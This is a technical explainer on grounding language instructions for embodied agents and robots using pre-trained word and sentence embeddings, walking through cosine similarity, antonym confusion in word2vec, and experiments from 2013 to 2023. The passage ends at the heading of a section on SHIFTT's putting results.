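# Pre-trained word and sentence embeddings as grounding for language goals in embodied agents

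## Goals, observations and meaning as vectors

An embodied agent is a machine or simulated character that senses its surroundings and acts in them, such as a robot arm over a kitchen table or a figure that walks through a virtual house. People can give an agent a goal in an ordinary sentence, but something has to connect the words with what the sensors register and what the motors do. Researchers call this connection grounding. A common way to build it starts with a model already trained on large amounts of text, or of text and images. The model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the agent then works with. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings.

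Language goals are attractive partly because anyone can give a robot an instruction such as "put the mug on the tray", while the older methods all require an expert. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a survey of language-guided robot arms, lists those methods as programming the robot's control rules, steering it by remote control, or writing a mathematical reward for each task.

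### The agent and its task

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen receives that instruction. At each moment it has an observation, such as a camera image and the position of its gripper, and it carries out an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing it. The policy is the function that maps the observation and the goal to the action. A language-conditioned policy takes the instruction or its embedding as an input. Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) built one in *BC-Z* that chooses a new arm movement ten times a second, so a single attempt at a task involves well over a hundred decisions.

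Policies of this kind come out of training. In imitation learning, the agent's designers record people doing the task and adjust the policy until its actions match theirs. In reinforcement learning the agent tries things out and receives a reward, a number that scores each step. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the standard definition. A policy π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

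r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For the mug, the obvious reward is 1 when the mug stands on the tray and 0 otherwise, but someone still has to work out how to detect that. The textbook formula that Yao and colleagues present for goal-directed agents gives a reward when the next state equals the goal state, which suits a goal specified as one exact arrangement of the world. Many arrangements can fulfill a sentence, since the mug can stand at either end of the tray with its handle pointing in any direction. In a simulator, a programmer can write a rule that checks the coordinates of the mug and tray, but the next instruction needs another rule, and in a real kitchen there are no coordinates to read. Luketina and colleagues therefore argued that using instructions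 more broadly requires an automatic way to check whether the task is complete.

### From words to vectors

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to a word, sentence or image. An encoder is frozen if its weights (the numbers it learned in its own training) stay unchanged while the agent trains.

Numbers learned from text can reflect meaning because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, a regularity that linguists described in the 1950s and that is known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but who reads of ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves with salty sauces, will guess that ongchoi (water spinach) is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in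 similar contexts. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, adds that similarity of meaning causes similarity of use, while the models infer meaning from use.

The simplest way to do this is to count how often words occur near each other. Jurafsky and Martin give figures from Wikipedia, in which "pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry", 60 times near "strawberry" and only 5 times near "digital". "Computer" occurs 1,670 times near "digital" and never near "strawberry". Each word's row of counts is a very long vector, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Later methods such as word2vec, which learns by predicting which words occur near each other, compress the information into 50 to 1,000 numbers. To get a vector for a whole sentence, one can average the vectors of its words, which is a form of pooling, or use an encoder that processes the sentence at once.

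Embeddings can place two words close together because the things they name are associated, even if those things are not alike. Coffee and cups share almost no features, but the words constantly occur together because people drink coffee from cups. How strongly the vectors reflect such associations depends on how much surrounding text the model takes into account. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which a window of two words on either side put "Hogwarts" closest to other fictional schools, while a window of five put it closest to "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". If a robot has learned to handle cups, the closeness of "mug" to "cup" is useful when somebody asks for a mug, but the closeness of "mug" to "coffee" is much less useful.

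### Measuring closeness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers. The cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

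Here is a made-up case. Suppose that in some tiny collection of texts we count how often three words occur near "coffee", "kitchen" and "waiter", in that order:

- mug = (4, 3, 0)
- cup = (3, 4, 0)
- tray = (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5, since 16 + 9 = 25. For mug and cup, the dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For mug and tray, the dot product is 4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 9, so the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. If the texts had mentioned cups twice as often, alongside the same words in the same proportions, the cup vector would be (6, 8, 0), with length 10. Its dot product with mug would double to 48, but the cosine would still be 48/50 = 0.96, because dividing by the lengths stops words from scoring high just for being common.

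### One-hot codes

The older alternative is to give each task a one-hot code. With five tasks, the code is a list of five numbers, with a 1 in the task's place and 0 everywhere else. Putting the mug on the tray is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), putting the cup on the tray is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and wiping the table is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes these codes as the most straightforward way to tell a policy which of many tasks to do. Any two different codes have a cosine of 0 and a straight-line distance of √2, so the mug task is as far from the cup task as it is from wiping the table. Nothing in the codes helps the policy apply what it learned from the mug task to the cup task. Adding a sixth task requires lengthening the list and training the policy again.

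Jang and colleagues compared one-hot codes with sentence embeddings from a frozen encoder, which turned each command into 512 numbers. On 21 of the tasks in its training data, their robot succeeded 42% of the time with the codes and 40% with the embeddings, so the embeddings brought no gain on familiar tasks. They did allow zero-shot tests, in which the robot is given commands for tasks absent from its training. It succeeded in these 32% of the time on average, ranging from 82% for "place sponge in tray" to 0% for "place banana in ceramic cup". Jang and colleagues attributed the failures more to the control of the arm than to the embedding, partly because the robot usually moved towards the right objects and then failed near the end of the movement.

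### Where the goal vector enters the agent

The BC-Z robot's policy takes the goal vector as an input, so π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, z), where z is the embedding of an instruction such as "put the mug on the tray". Training determines how the policy uses each number in z. Luketina and colleagues already described giving the policy an instruction embedding as a common approach in 2019. In earlier work, researchers parsed instructions into a formal language.

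The goal vector can also be used to judge the outcome. In one version, a program or captioning model describes what happened, for example "the mug is on the tray", and an encoder turns the description into a vector. The cosine between this vector and the goal vector becomes the reward, or the test of whether the agent has finished. In a variant without the cosine, Kwon and others (cited by Yao and colleagues) gave the language model GPT-3 a transcript of the agent's behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour met a written objective.

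The goal text can also be compared directly with the camera image, without first describing the image in words. This requires an image encoder and a text encoder that produce comparable vectors, so developers train the two together on images paired with captions. Yao and colleagues give the example of ZSRM, which computes the similarity between the current camera image and the goal text at every step and uses it as the reward. ZSRM can handle some new goals without retraining the reward model, but it does worse on tasks that depend on spatial relations.

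These arrangements can fail in different ways. A policy that receives the whole vector can, with enough suitable training, learn to depend on the few numbers that separate "mug" from "cup". Cosine similarity reduces the whole vector to a single score by a fixed formula, so a distinction that occupies a small part of the vector may hardly change the score. If a robot told to fetch the mug brings the cup, the embedding may not have encoded the difference, the cosine score may have barely reflected it, or the policy may not have used it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better encoder won't help if the policy doesn't use the instruction.

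### The symbol grounding problem

None of this explains why the word "mug" refers to mugs. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not depend on the people who interpret them. He compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries and the reader never learns what anything means. Somebody who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for somebody learning a first language, which he considered the closer analogy to a purely symbolic model of the mind.

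Harnad proposed connecting names to the world through the senses. A system would learn from sensory input which features reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to those features. It would do the same for stripes. The description "horse with stripes" would then be connected to the world through those two names, and the system could recognise its first zebra from the description alone. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features.

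That makes embeddings an awkward case. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, whereas John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument, about a man who answers in Chinese by following rules he does not understand, also targeted neural networks. Encoders are neural networks or close relatives of them. But an encoder trained only on text lacks the sensory input that Harnad's solution requires. It places "mug" near "cup" and "coffee" based only on other words, which looks much like Harnad's dictionary with distances added. Boleda separates two complaints. One is that the model's knowledge comes from text alone, which training on images as well partly addresses. The other is about reference, since a speaker who says "the mug" usually means one particular mug. In July 2026, Boleda considered this second issue still unresolved.

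Luketina and colleagues use "grounding" in a more modest sense, to mean learning which words correspond to which features of the environment. An agent could do this well and Harnad's question about intrinsic meaning would still be open.

### Similarity and fulfilment

Understanding an instruction such as "put the mug on the tray" requires at least knowing the conditions under which it is fulfilled. These conditions may concern how the task is done as well as its result, as in "put the mug on the tray without spilling" or "avoid the scorpion", an example from Luketina and colleagues. Apart from borderline cases, the conditions are either met or not, whereas cosine similarity comes in degrees.

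Harnad made much the same distinction for perception. He used "discrimination" for the relative judgment of whether two inputs differ, and by how much, and "identification" for the absolute judgment of whether an input belongs to a category, such as whether an animal is a horse. He argued that overall resemblance is not enough for identification, because the appearances of different things blend into one another. Identification requires the particular features that separate members of a category from the nonmembers most easily mistaken for them. Comparing two embeddings is a form of discrimination, but checking whether a robot has done what it was asked requires identification.

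The made-up vectors show that a report can be very similar to a goal even when the goal hasn't been met. Averaging the vectors for "mug" and "tray" to represent the goal gives (2, 3, 2). Averaging "cup" and "tray" to represent a report that the cup is on the tray gives (1.5, 3.5, 2). The cosine between them is 17.5/17.73, or about 0.99. If "cup" in the report refers to the mug the user had in mind, the robot has finished, but if it refers to a different vessel and the mug is still on the shelf, the robot has failed. The score is 0.99 in both cases, so no cut-off for turning similarity into a yes or no can separate them.

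There is still an argument for graded rewards. Yao and colleagues explain that a reward given only on completion is simple to define, but an agent exploring at random may rarely earn it, so learning is slow. A reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal can guide it along the way. But the reward has to track progress on the task, which is different from closeness in meaning. If the goal is "The mug is on the tray", a robot holding the mug just above the tray has almost finished. "The cup is on the tray" is close in meaning to the goal, but it can be true even if the robot has not touched the mug.

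Other systems learn directly to judge whether an instruction has been fulfilled. In LOReL, which Yao and colleagues also describe, a classifier compares the initial situation with the current one and predicts whether the change between them satisfies the instruction. It learns this from recorded demonstrations, and it struggles with fine manipulation and with scenes that involve several objects. Cosine similarity between pre-trained embeddings needs no demonstrations, which is a large part of why so many researchers have tried it as a reward.

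## Word vectors as robot commands, 2013 to 2020

Several early experiments with pre-trained embeddings in robots used commands of one to three words. The vectors came from word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013. Experimenters hoped that a robot trained to obey "stop" would also obey "halt", because the two words have similar vectors. But the same process also gives similar vectors to opposites such as "forward" and "backward".

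### How word2vec learns

The skip-gram version of word2vec is trained to predict the words that surround a given word in a text. Doing this directly requires computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step, and a vocabulary can hold 100,000 to 10 million words. To avoid this, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, which trains the model to classify whether a word's possible neighbour comes from the text or from a random draw.

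For each real pair, training tries to maximise

log σ(u_c · v_w) + log σ(−u₁ · v_w) + … + log σ(−u_k · v_w)

Here w is a word in the text, v_w is its vector, and u_c is the context vector of c, a word that occurs near w. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. The vectors u₁ to u_k belong to k randomly drawn words, where k is between 5 and 20 for small collections of text and can be as low as 2 to 5 for large ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first term grows as the dot product of the real pair rises, and the others grow as the dot products of the random pairs fall. Words are drawn in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, an exponent that Mikolov and colleagues chose because it worked best in their tests.

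Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, found the original account "somewhat cryptic" and wrote out the reasoning behind it. In the same year they also worked out what the training converges to, a result that *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) restates. If the vectors were long enough to fit every pair exactly, they would satisfy

v_w · u_c = log(observed / expected) − log k

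where "observed" is how often c occurs near w, and "expected" is how often it would occur there if w's neighbours were random draws. When the draws follow plain word frequencies, the first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

A made-up example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose "stop" has 1,000 neighbours in a collection of texts, 20 of them are "traffic", random draws produce "traffic" 0.2% of the time, and k is 5. The 1,000 real pairs then come with 5,000 random ones, about 10 of which contain "traffic". So when the model receives "stop" with "traffic", the pair is real 20 times out of 30. The best answer is therefore a probability of 2/3, which σ gives when the dot product is 0.69. The formula gives the same value, because "traffic" appears 20 times among the real neighbours when 2 would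 be expected by chance, and log(20/2) − log 5 = 0.69.

The training objective's only information about a word's meaning is which words appear near it, and how often. If "halt" and "stop" have the same neighbours in the same proportions, their vectors have the same target dot product with every context vector, so training pushes them together.

Google published pre-trained vectors of 300 numbers each for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news. Mikolov later explained, in a post quoted in Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, that these came from word2vec's other version, continuous bag-of-words, which predicts a word from its neighbours. That version also gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

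### Opposites share their neighbours

Opposites fit into many of the same sentences, so they have many neighbouring words in common. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" differ by one word. The overlap isn't complete, however. In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) give the example of "formal" and "informal". Both occur with "issue", but "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms, while "rumor" occurs with "informal" and its synonyms.

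Nguyen and colleagues measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms from opposites. They took 2,100 word pairs, half synonyms and half opposites, and calculated in effect how often a synonym pair scores higher than a pair of opposites. Guessing would give 0.5. Skip-gram vectors gave 0.64 for adjectives, 0.66 for nouns and 0.65 for verbs. Adding lists of synonyms and opposites to the training raised these figures to 0.90, 0.72 and 0.81.

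Part of the problem is the comparison by cosine, which misses some of the information in the vectors. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a small network to convert existing vectors into new ones in which synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. They used 65,292 labelled pairs for training and 14,788 pairs of entirely different words for testing. A classifier correctly identified 67% of the test pairs as synonyms or opposites using the original word2vec vectors, and 85% using the converted ones. Since the network was not trained on any of the test words, it must have drawn the distinction from the original vectors. With vectors from FastText, a relative of word2vec, it still placed "receive" close to "give" and "ceiling" close to "floor", pairs that a household robot needs to tell apart.

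Much larger models show the same pattern. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity hardly separated synonyms from opposites in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors recognised opposites with up to 98% accuracy and synonyms with 74%.

### Six commands for a simulated robot

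Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019), in *Word2vec to behavior*, tested whether a robot could make use of these similarities. They gave simulated robots six one-word commands. Two of them, "forward" and "backward", call for movement, and the other four, "stop", "halt", "suspend" and "cease", all call for standing still. In each run they left out one of the four at random, trained the robot on the remaining five commands, and then tested it on the missing word. The cosine similarities between the six vectors were:

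| | stop | halt | cease | suspend | backward | forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| halt | 0.61 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| cease | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| suspend | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| backward | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.42 |
| forward | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 1 |

In word2vec, "forward" and "backward" have a higher similarity score (0.42) than "stop" and "suspend" (0.38), even though the first pair requires opposite movements and the second requires the same behaviour. No cut-off could therefore accept every pair of words meaning "stop" and still reject "forward" with "backward". The low score for "stop" and "suspend" may be due to news writing, where "suspend" mostly applies to players, licences and trading. Word2vec has a single vector for all senses of a spelling,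 whereas later encoders such as BERT compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in.

Nearest neighbours work better than a cut-off here. Whichever stop word is missing, the closest of the other five commands is another stop word, with a score of at least 0.57, so a robot that copied the behaviour of the closest known command would always pass the test. If "backward" were missing instead, its closest neighbour would be "forward", and the same robot would drive the wrong way. Matthews and colleagues left out only stop words, so their experiment tests only the case in which similarity helps.

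The robot's controller was a very small neural network built around five neurons, each connected to itself and to the other four. Before the robot moved, the program fed in the command vector one number at a time through a single input neuron, and the five neurons updated after each number. The program then disconnected that input and connected the robot's motors and any sensors, so only the state of the five neurons still carried the command. The robot had 25 simulated seconds to act. For "forward" and "backward", its score was the distance it covered in the commanded direction. For the stop words, it scored better the closer it finished to its starting point.

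Matthews and colleagues trained the controllers with an evolutionary algorithm. Each run kept a population of 50 controllers and lasted 6,000 generations. In every generation, the algorithm copied the controllers, changed one random connection in each copy, and selected for high scores. It also protected newer lineages from being crowded out by older ones.

There were six body designs. One was a four-legged robot with touch sensors in its lower legs, and another was two cylinders joined by a hinge. The other four were versions of a ball with a pendulum inside. They differed in whether the pendulum swung in one direction or two and whether they had sensors. Each body had 100 runs with the real vectors and 100 with shuffled ones, for a total of 1,200 runs.

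Three of the five training commands meant "stop", so a robot could pass the test without using word similarity, by learning to stand still by default and memorising the two exceptions. To rule this out, Matthews and colleagues ran controls in which they shuffled the numbers in each word's vector, using a different random order for each word. A controller could still tell the commands apart and memorise them, but "halt" and "stop" no longer had similar vectors. In the published sample, their similarity fell from 0.61 to −0.02.

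With both kinds of vector, the robots moved significantly more on the movement commands than on the stop commands. In four of the six bodies, robots with real vectors moved less on the stop word left out of training than robots with shuffled vectors did. The other two bodies showed no significant difference. Matthews and colleagues take this as evidence that a body's shape affects how well it can match actions to words. Even with real vectors, the robots usually obeyed that word less well than the stop words they had trained on, except for the four-legged robot.

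Matthews and colleagues then retrained the four-legged robot with two commands for each behaviour. The movement commands were "forward" and its misspelling "foward", and "backward" and "backwards". For stopping, they trained the robot on two of the words "stop", "suspend" and "cease" and tested it on the third. Most of the commands called for movement, so a robot that had only memorised them would tend to move in response to an unfamiliar vector. With shuffled vectors, the robot moved almost as much on the new stop word as on the movement commands. With real vectors, its movement on the new word did not differ significantly from its movement on the trained stop words. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because standing still was no longer the obvious default.

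They also corrected the reward for stopping so that it penalised all movement. The original score depended only on where the robot finished, so a robot that rocked back and forth around its starting point could score well. That would be a false positive reward, meaning one given for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction.

### Telling "forward" from "backward"

A similarity of 0.42 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, which leaves a controller plenty to work with. Suppose we scale every vector to length 1, so that dot products equal cosines, and build a neuron whose weights are the "forward" vector minus the "backward" vector. For any word, the neuron's output is then the word's similarity to "forward" minus its similarity to "backward". The table gives:

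- forward: 1 − 0.42 = 0.58
- backward: 0.42 − 1 = −0.58
- halt: 0.15 − 0.17 = −0.02
- stop: 0.13 − 0.17 = −0.04
- suspend: 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02
- cease: 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03

If positive outputs drive the robot forward and negative ones drive it back, it will obey "forward" and "backward" and barely move for the other four. The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, leaving their differences. Cosine similarity can't do this because its formula is fixed. However, the neuron doesn't represent stopping, and would probably leave the robot standing still for "banana" as well.

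The controllers had to evolve their own solution, which was probably messier. They did so because a controller that treated "forward" and "backward" alike lost points on one of them. If training had included only "forward" and the stop words, the reward would not have favored controllers that treated "backward" differently.

In *Embodying pre-trained word embeddings through robot actions*, Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) studied words with opposite meanings using a real robot, the small humanoid NAO. The robot had to push, pull or slide coloured cubes, slowly or fast, following descriptions such as "push red slowly". Each of the eight basic words had four synonyms. The researchers trained on four words from each group of five and tested on the fifth. They also compared a model that used the word2vec vectors directly with one that first passed them through an extra layer trained on the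 robot's movements.

Cosine similarity did not clearly separate words meaning "slowly" from words meaning "fast" in the original vectors. The extra layer moved the two groups apart. But when all three words were new, the model without the layer got the speed right about 95% of the time, compared with 93% for the model with it, which failed on "rapidly". So the policy could distinguish these opposites despite their high cosine similarity.

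The layer did help with the task as a whole. With three new words, the robot's success rate rose from 31% to 61% on movements from the training set, and from 28% to 56% on new combinations of movement and cube arrangement. Many of the remaining failures came from the word "olive", which the robot treated as red. Toyoda and colleagues explain that olive is a yellowish green, and that its vector ended up between the yellow and green words, where the red words happened to be. These failures were at least partly due to the vector, which came from text and did not place olive clearly among the greens.

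### A physical robot and an online crowd

Matthews and colleagues also built a four-legged robot with 12 motors to test their method outside the simulator. They evolved controllers for a simulated version of it and transferred 12 of them to the physical robot, six trained with real vectors and six with shuffled ones. They report that the simulated behaviour did not transfer adequately. Some controllers did make the robot move differently for "forward", "backward" and "stop", but two of the three they give as examples had been trained with shuffled vectors. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the embeddings, because the controllers did not move the physical robot as they had moved the simulated one.

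They name two further limitations. The command enters the network only once, before the robot moves, so later sensor readings can overwrite it. Someone also has to write a scoring rule for each group of synonyms, which is hard for a command like "be interesting".

In *Crowd grounding*, a 2020 follow-up, Matthews and Bongard tried to do without scoring rules. For more than nine months they streamed pairs of simulated robots on Twitch. Viewers suggested commands and voted for the robot that obeyed better, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the robots' bodies and controllers in response. Viewers proposed 641 commands, from "walking" to "math". Of more than two million evaluations, only about 1.2% received a vote.

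Matthews and Bongard tested whether robots behaved alike under commands with similar vectors. They counted two commands as behaviourally close if viewers who preferred robot A to robot B under one command also preferred A under the other. Across all the commands, this measure did not correlate with the distance between the word vectors. When they kept only commands with many votes, the two correlated weakly, at 0.25 at most. They also tested the six largest families of related bodies separately and found a significant relationship in only one.

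Even the weak correlation may have little to do with the embeddings. A robot that always walks, whatever its command, would tend to win the votes for both "walking" and "running", two words with similar meanings. The voters' understanding of the words could therefore produce the correlation even if the embeddings had no effect on the robot's behavior. A control with shuffled vectors, as in the 2019 experiment, could have tested this, but Matthews and Bongard did not run one.

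### Choosing an earlier skill by its name

Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré (2020), in *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, used word similarity to decide which of an agent's existing skills might help it learn a new one. Their agent starts in the corridor of a simulated flat with a bathroom, a kitchen and a bedroom, and has 500 steps to find a named object, such as the bathtub. It has no map and relies on camera images. The objects are plain cubes and spheres in arbitrary colours, so the agent can't recognise a bathtub by its shape. The agent earns a reward for getting closer to the object and a bonus for reaching it.

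Reinforcement learning agents often explore by taking a random action some fraction ε of the time. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues replaced part of this random exploration with an old skill. When the agent has to learn a new goal, the program compares the goal's word vector with those of the goals it has already mastered, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity. At each step the agent then

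- takes the action its new policy rates best, with probability 1 − ε
- takes the action its old policy would choose for the selected goal, with probability εα
- takes a random action, with probability ε(1 − α).

They set α to 0.2, so while ε is close to 1, about a fifth of the agent's actions come from the old skill.

The agent had already learned to reach the shower, toilet, bed and toaster, and its new goal was the bathtub. "Shower" was the word most similar to "bathtub", and the shower skill helped most. "Toilet" was second in similarity, and the toilet skill was about as useful. When guided by the bed or toaster skill, the agent headed for the wrong room and did worse than an agent that started with no earlier skill.

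The method depends on associations between different objects. Showers and bathtubs, for example, tend to be in the same room and in the same texts. Similarly, the closeness of "mug" to "coffee" could help a robot work out where mugs are kept. Mistakes also do less harm than they would if the cosine score were the reward, because the reward still measures the distance to the actual bathtub. A badly chosen guide therefore wastes time without changing the goal. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested the transfer with one new goal in one flat, averaged over three runs. In a home with an unusual layout, the guide could mislead the agent.

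### How much the pre-training adds

For familiar goals, pre-training seems to add very little. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues also trained their agent on four goals with either one-hot codes or word vectors, and found no significant disadvantage to the vectors. The vectors did slightly better while the agent was exploring a lot, but the codes did slightly better later. In the 2019 experiment, real vectors gave significantly better training scores than shuffled ones in only one of the six bodies. The BC-Z robot also got nearly identical results with codes and sentence embeddings on familiar tasks.

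A later comparison shows that embeddings can help without any pre-training. Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach one of two objects, following instructions such as "reach the green cube". They gave each word either a one-hot code or a vector that started as random numbers and changed during training. When the arm touched the wrong object, their system relabelled the attempt with an instruction that it did fulfil, so that the agent could learn from it. In one version fixed rules supplied the new instruction, and in the other a neural network generated it. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

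| Colours and shapes | Possible instructions | Rules: one-hot | Rules: learned vectors | Network: one-hot | Network: learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 1 shape | 9 | 48 | 82 | 61 | 84 |
| 9 colours, 1 shape | 27 | 30 | 41 | 16 | 37 |
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 27 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| 9 colours, 3 shapes | 81 | 12 | 22 | 14 | 40 |

The learned vectors did better in every case, and the gain cannot have come from a text corpus. Röder and colleagues suggest that the vectors came to reflect similarities between the colours and shapes in the task. But a network given one-hot codes also learns weights for each word in its first layer, which work much like an embedding. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra layer and how it trains.

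So a robot whose embeddings beat one-hot codes on familiar instructions has not necessarily gained anything from the text its encoder learned from. Shuffled vectors are a better comparison because they keep the same numbers and remove only the similarities. The benefit of pre-training shows up with new words, as it did for the missing stop word in four of the six bodies. Röder's arm could learn from its rewards that "box", "block" and "square" all refer to the same kind of object, but it would have either no vector for "crate" or one with its random starting numbers.

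## Sentence encoders as the instruction input of a policy, 2018 to 2023

Pre-trained word vectors can help a robot that has learned "box" to deal with "crate", but people usually give instructions in sentences. From 2018, researchers could use encoders that process a whole sentence and adjust each word's vector to its context. They fed the encoder's output to the policy, usually without updating the encoder's weights. One such agent learned from computer-generated commands and then followed instructions typed by humans about as well as other people did, although its task involved only one verb and two destinations.

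### How BERT encodes a sentence

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that many of these experiments used. BERT is a Transformer, a neural network built around an operation called attention. It splits a sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so common words stay whole and rare ones break into fragments. Each piece starts with a vector that depends only on the piece and its position. A stack of layers, 12 in the smaller of the two main versions, then updates all the vectors.

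Attention mixes information between words. For each word i, a layer computes three vectors from the current one: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query with the key of every word j in the sentence and turns the results into weights:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / (exp(q_i · k₁ / √d) + exp(q_i · k₂ / √d) + …)

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The weights for word i add up to 1, and the layer builds the word's new vector from the weighted sum a_i1 v₁ + a_i2 v₂ + … Training determines how the layer computes queries, keys and values, and therefore how much each word influences the others.

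In a made-up example, "coach" can mean a bus or a sports trainer. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for vehicles and one for sport, with coach = (1, 1), station = (2, 0) and players = (0, 2), and attention weights "coach" and its neighbour at 0.5 each. The vector for "coach" then becomes (1.5, 0.5) next to "station" and (0.5, 1.5) next to "players". If bus = (1, 0), the cosine between "bus" and "coach" is 0.95 near "station" but only 0.32 near "players". Word2vec would give the same score in both contexts.

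Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words in 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random and replaced 80% of these with a blank marker. Because the marker never appears in ordinary use, they replaced another 10% with random pieces and left the last 10% unchanged. The model can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. But "tray", "table" and "bed" all fit "put the mug on the ___", so masked-word training still favours similar vectors for words that fit the same sentences, including opposites.

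BERT produces one vector per word piece, but most policies take one vector per instruction. The simplest way to pool the vectors is to average those from BERT's last layer. "Put the mug on the tray" and "put the tray on the mug" have the same average with word2vec vectors but can have different averages with BERT's, because each BERT vector depends on the word's position and neighbours. Some researchers instead use the vector of a marker placed at the start of every input. BERT's developers used this vector to train the model to predict whether one sentence follows another, and warned that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

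### Why researchers froze the encoder

Devlin and colleagues mostly fine-tuned BERT, adjusting all its weights for each new task. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, decided against this because their agents needed millions of attempts to learn a task, and so many updates on a few computer-generated sentences would have fitted BERT to those sentences. The commands in one of their tasks contained only 19 different words, including "tray" but not "box". Nothing in that training would have preserved a useful relation between the vectors for the two words as the weights changed.

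Freezing the encoder also saves computation, since a program can encode each instruction once and reuse the vector at every step of every attempt. The loss in accuracy can be small. When Devlin and colleagues used BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text, a small trained network on top of frozen BERT scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning. That test involved only text, though, and a robot's policy also has to connect the words with what the camera shows.

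### Training on templates and testing on people

Hill and colleagues at DeepMind developed SHIFTT (Simulation-to-Human Instruction Following via Transfer from Text). Writing millions of instructions by hand is impractical, so a program generates them from templates such as "Put a mug on the tray". An agent that learns language only from templates tends to fail when a person writes "place the mug in a container". SHIFTT trains an agent that has a pre-trained encoder on template instructions, then tests it on instructions from people.

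The agent was a simulated character in a room four metres square, with a low-resolution camera view and 26 possible actions. A program checked the positions of the objects and gave a reward of 1 for success. The embedding was only an input to the policy, so the reward did not depend on a similarity score.

In the finding task, the room held two objects drawn from 80 kinds, and the command was "Find a" followed by the name of one of them. The agent had to lift that object more than a metre off the ground and hold it there for five time steps. Lifting the wrong one ended the attempt, so an agent that picked at random would score 0.5. Training took about 7 million attempts.

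In the putting task, the agent was told which of three movable objects to put on either a bed or a tray. Any wrong placement ended the attempt, and a random placement would succeed one time in six (0.17). The task was too hard to learn directly, so Hill and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of two easier tasks, finding the same objects and putting them near the bed or tray. They stopped training after 30 million attempts.

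For the synonym tests, native English speakers supplied other names for the objects. In the putting task, "mug" became "cup", "bus" became "coach" and "train" became "locomotive". For the human instructions, people looked at a red object and a white bed or tray and typed a request to put one on the other, without mentioning colours. They used 180 different words and made mistakes. One wrote "Keep the cup in atub", and another called the train a tractor.

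### The putting results

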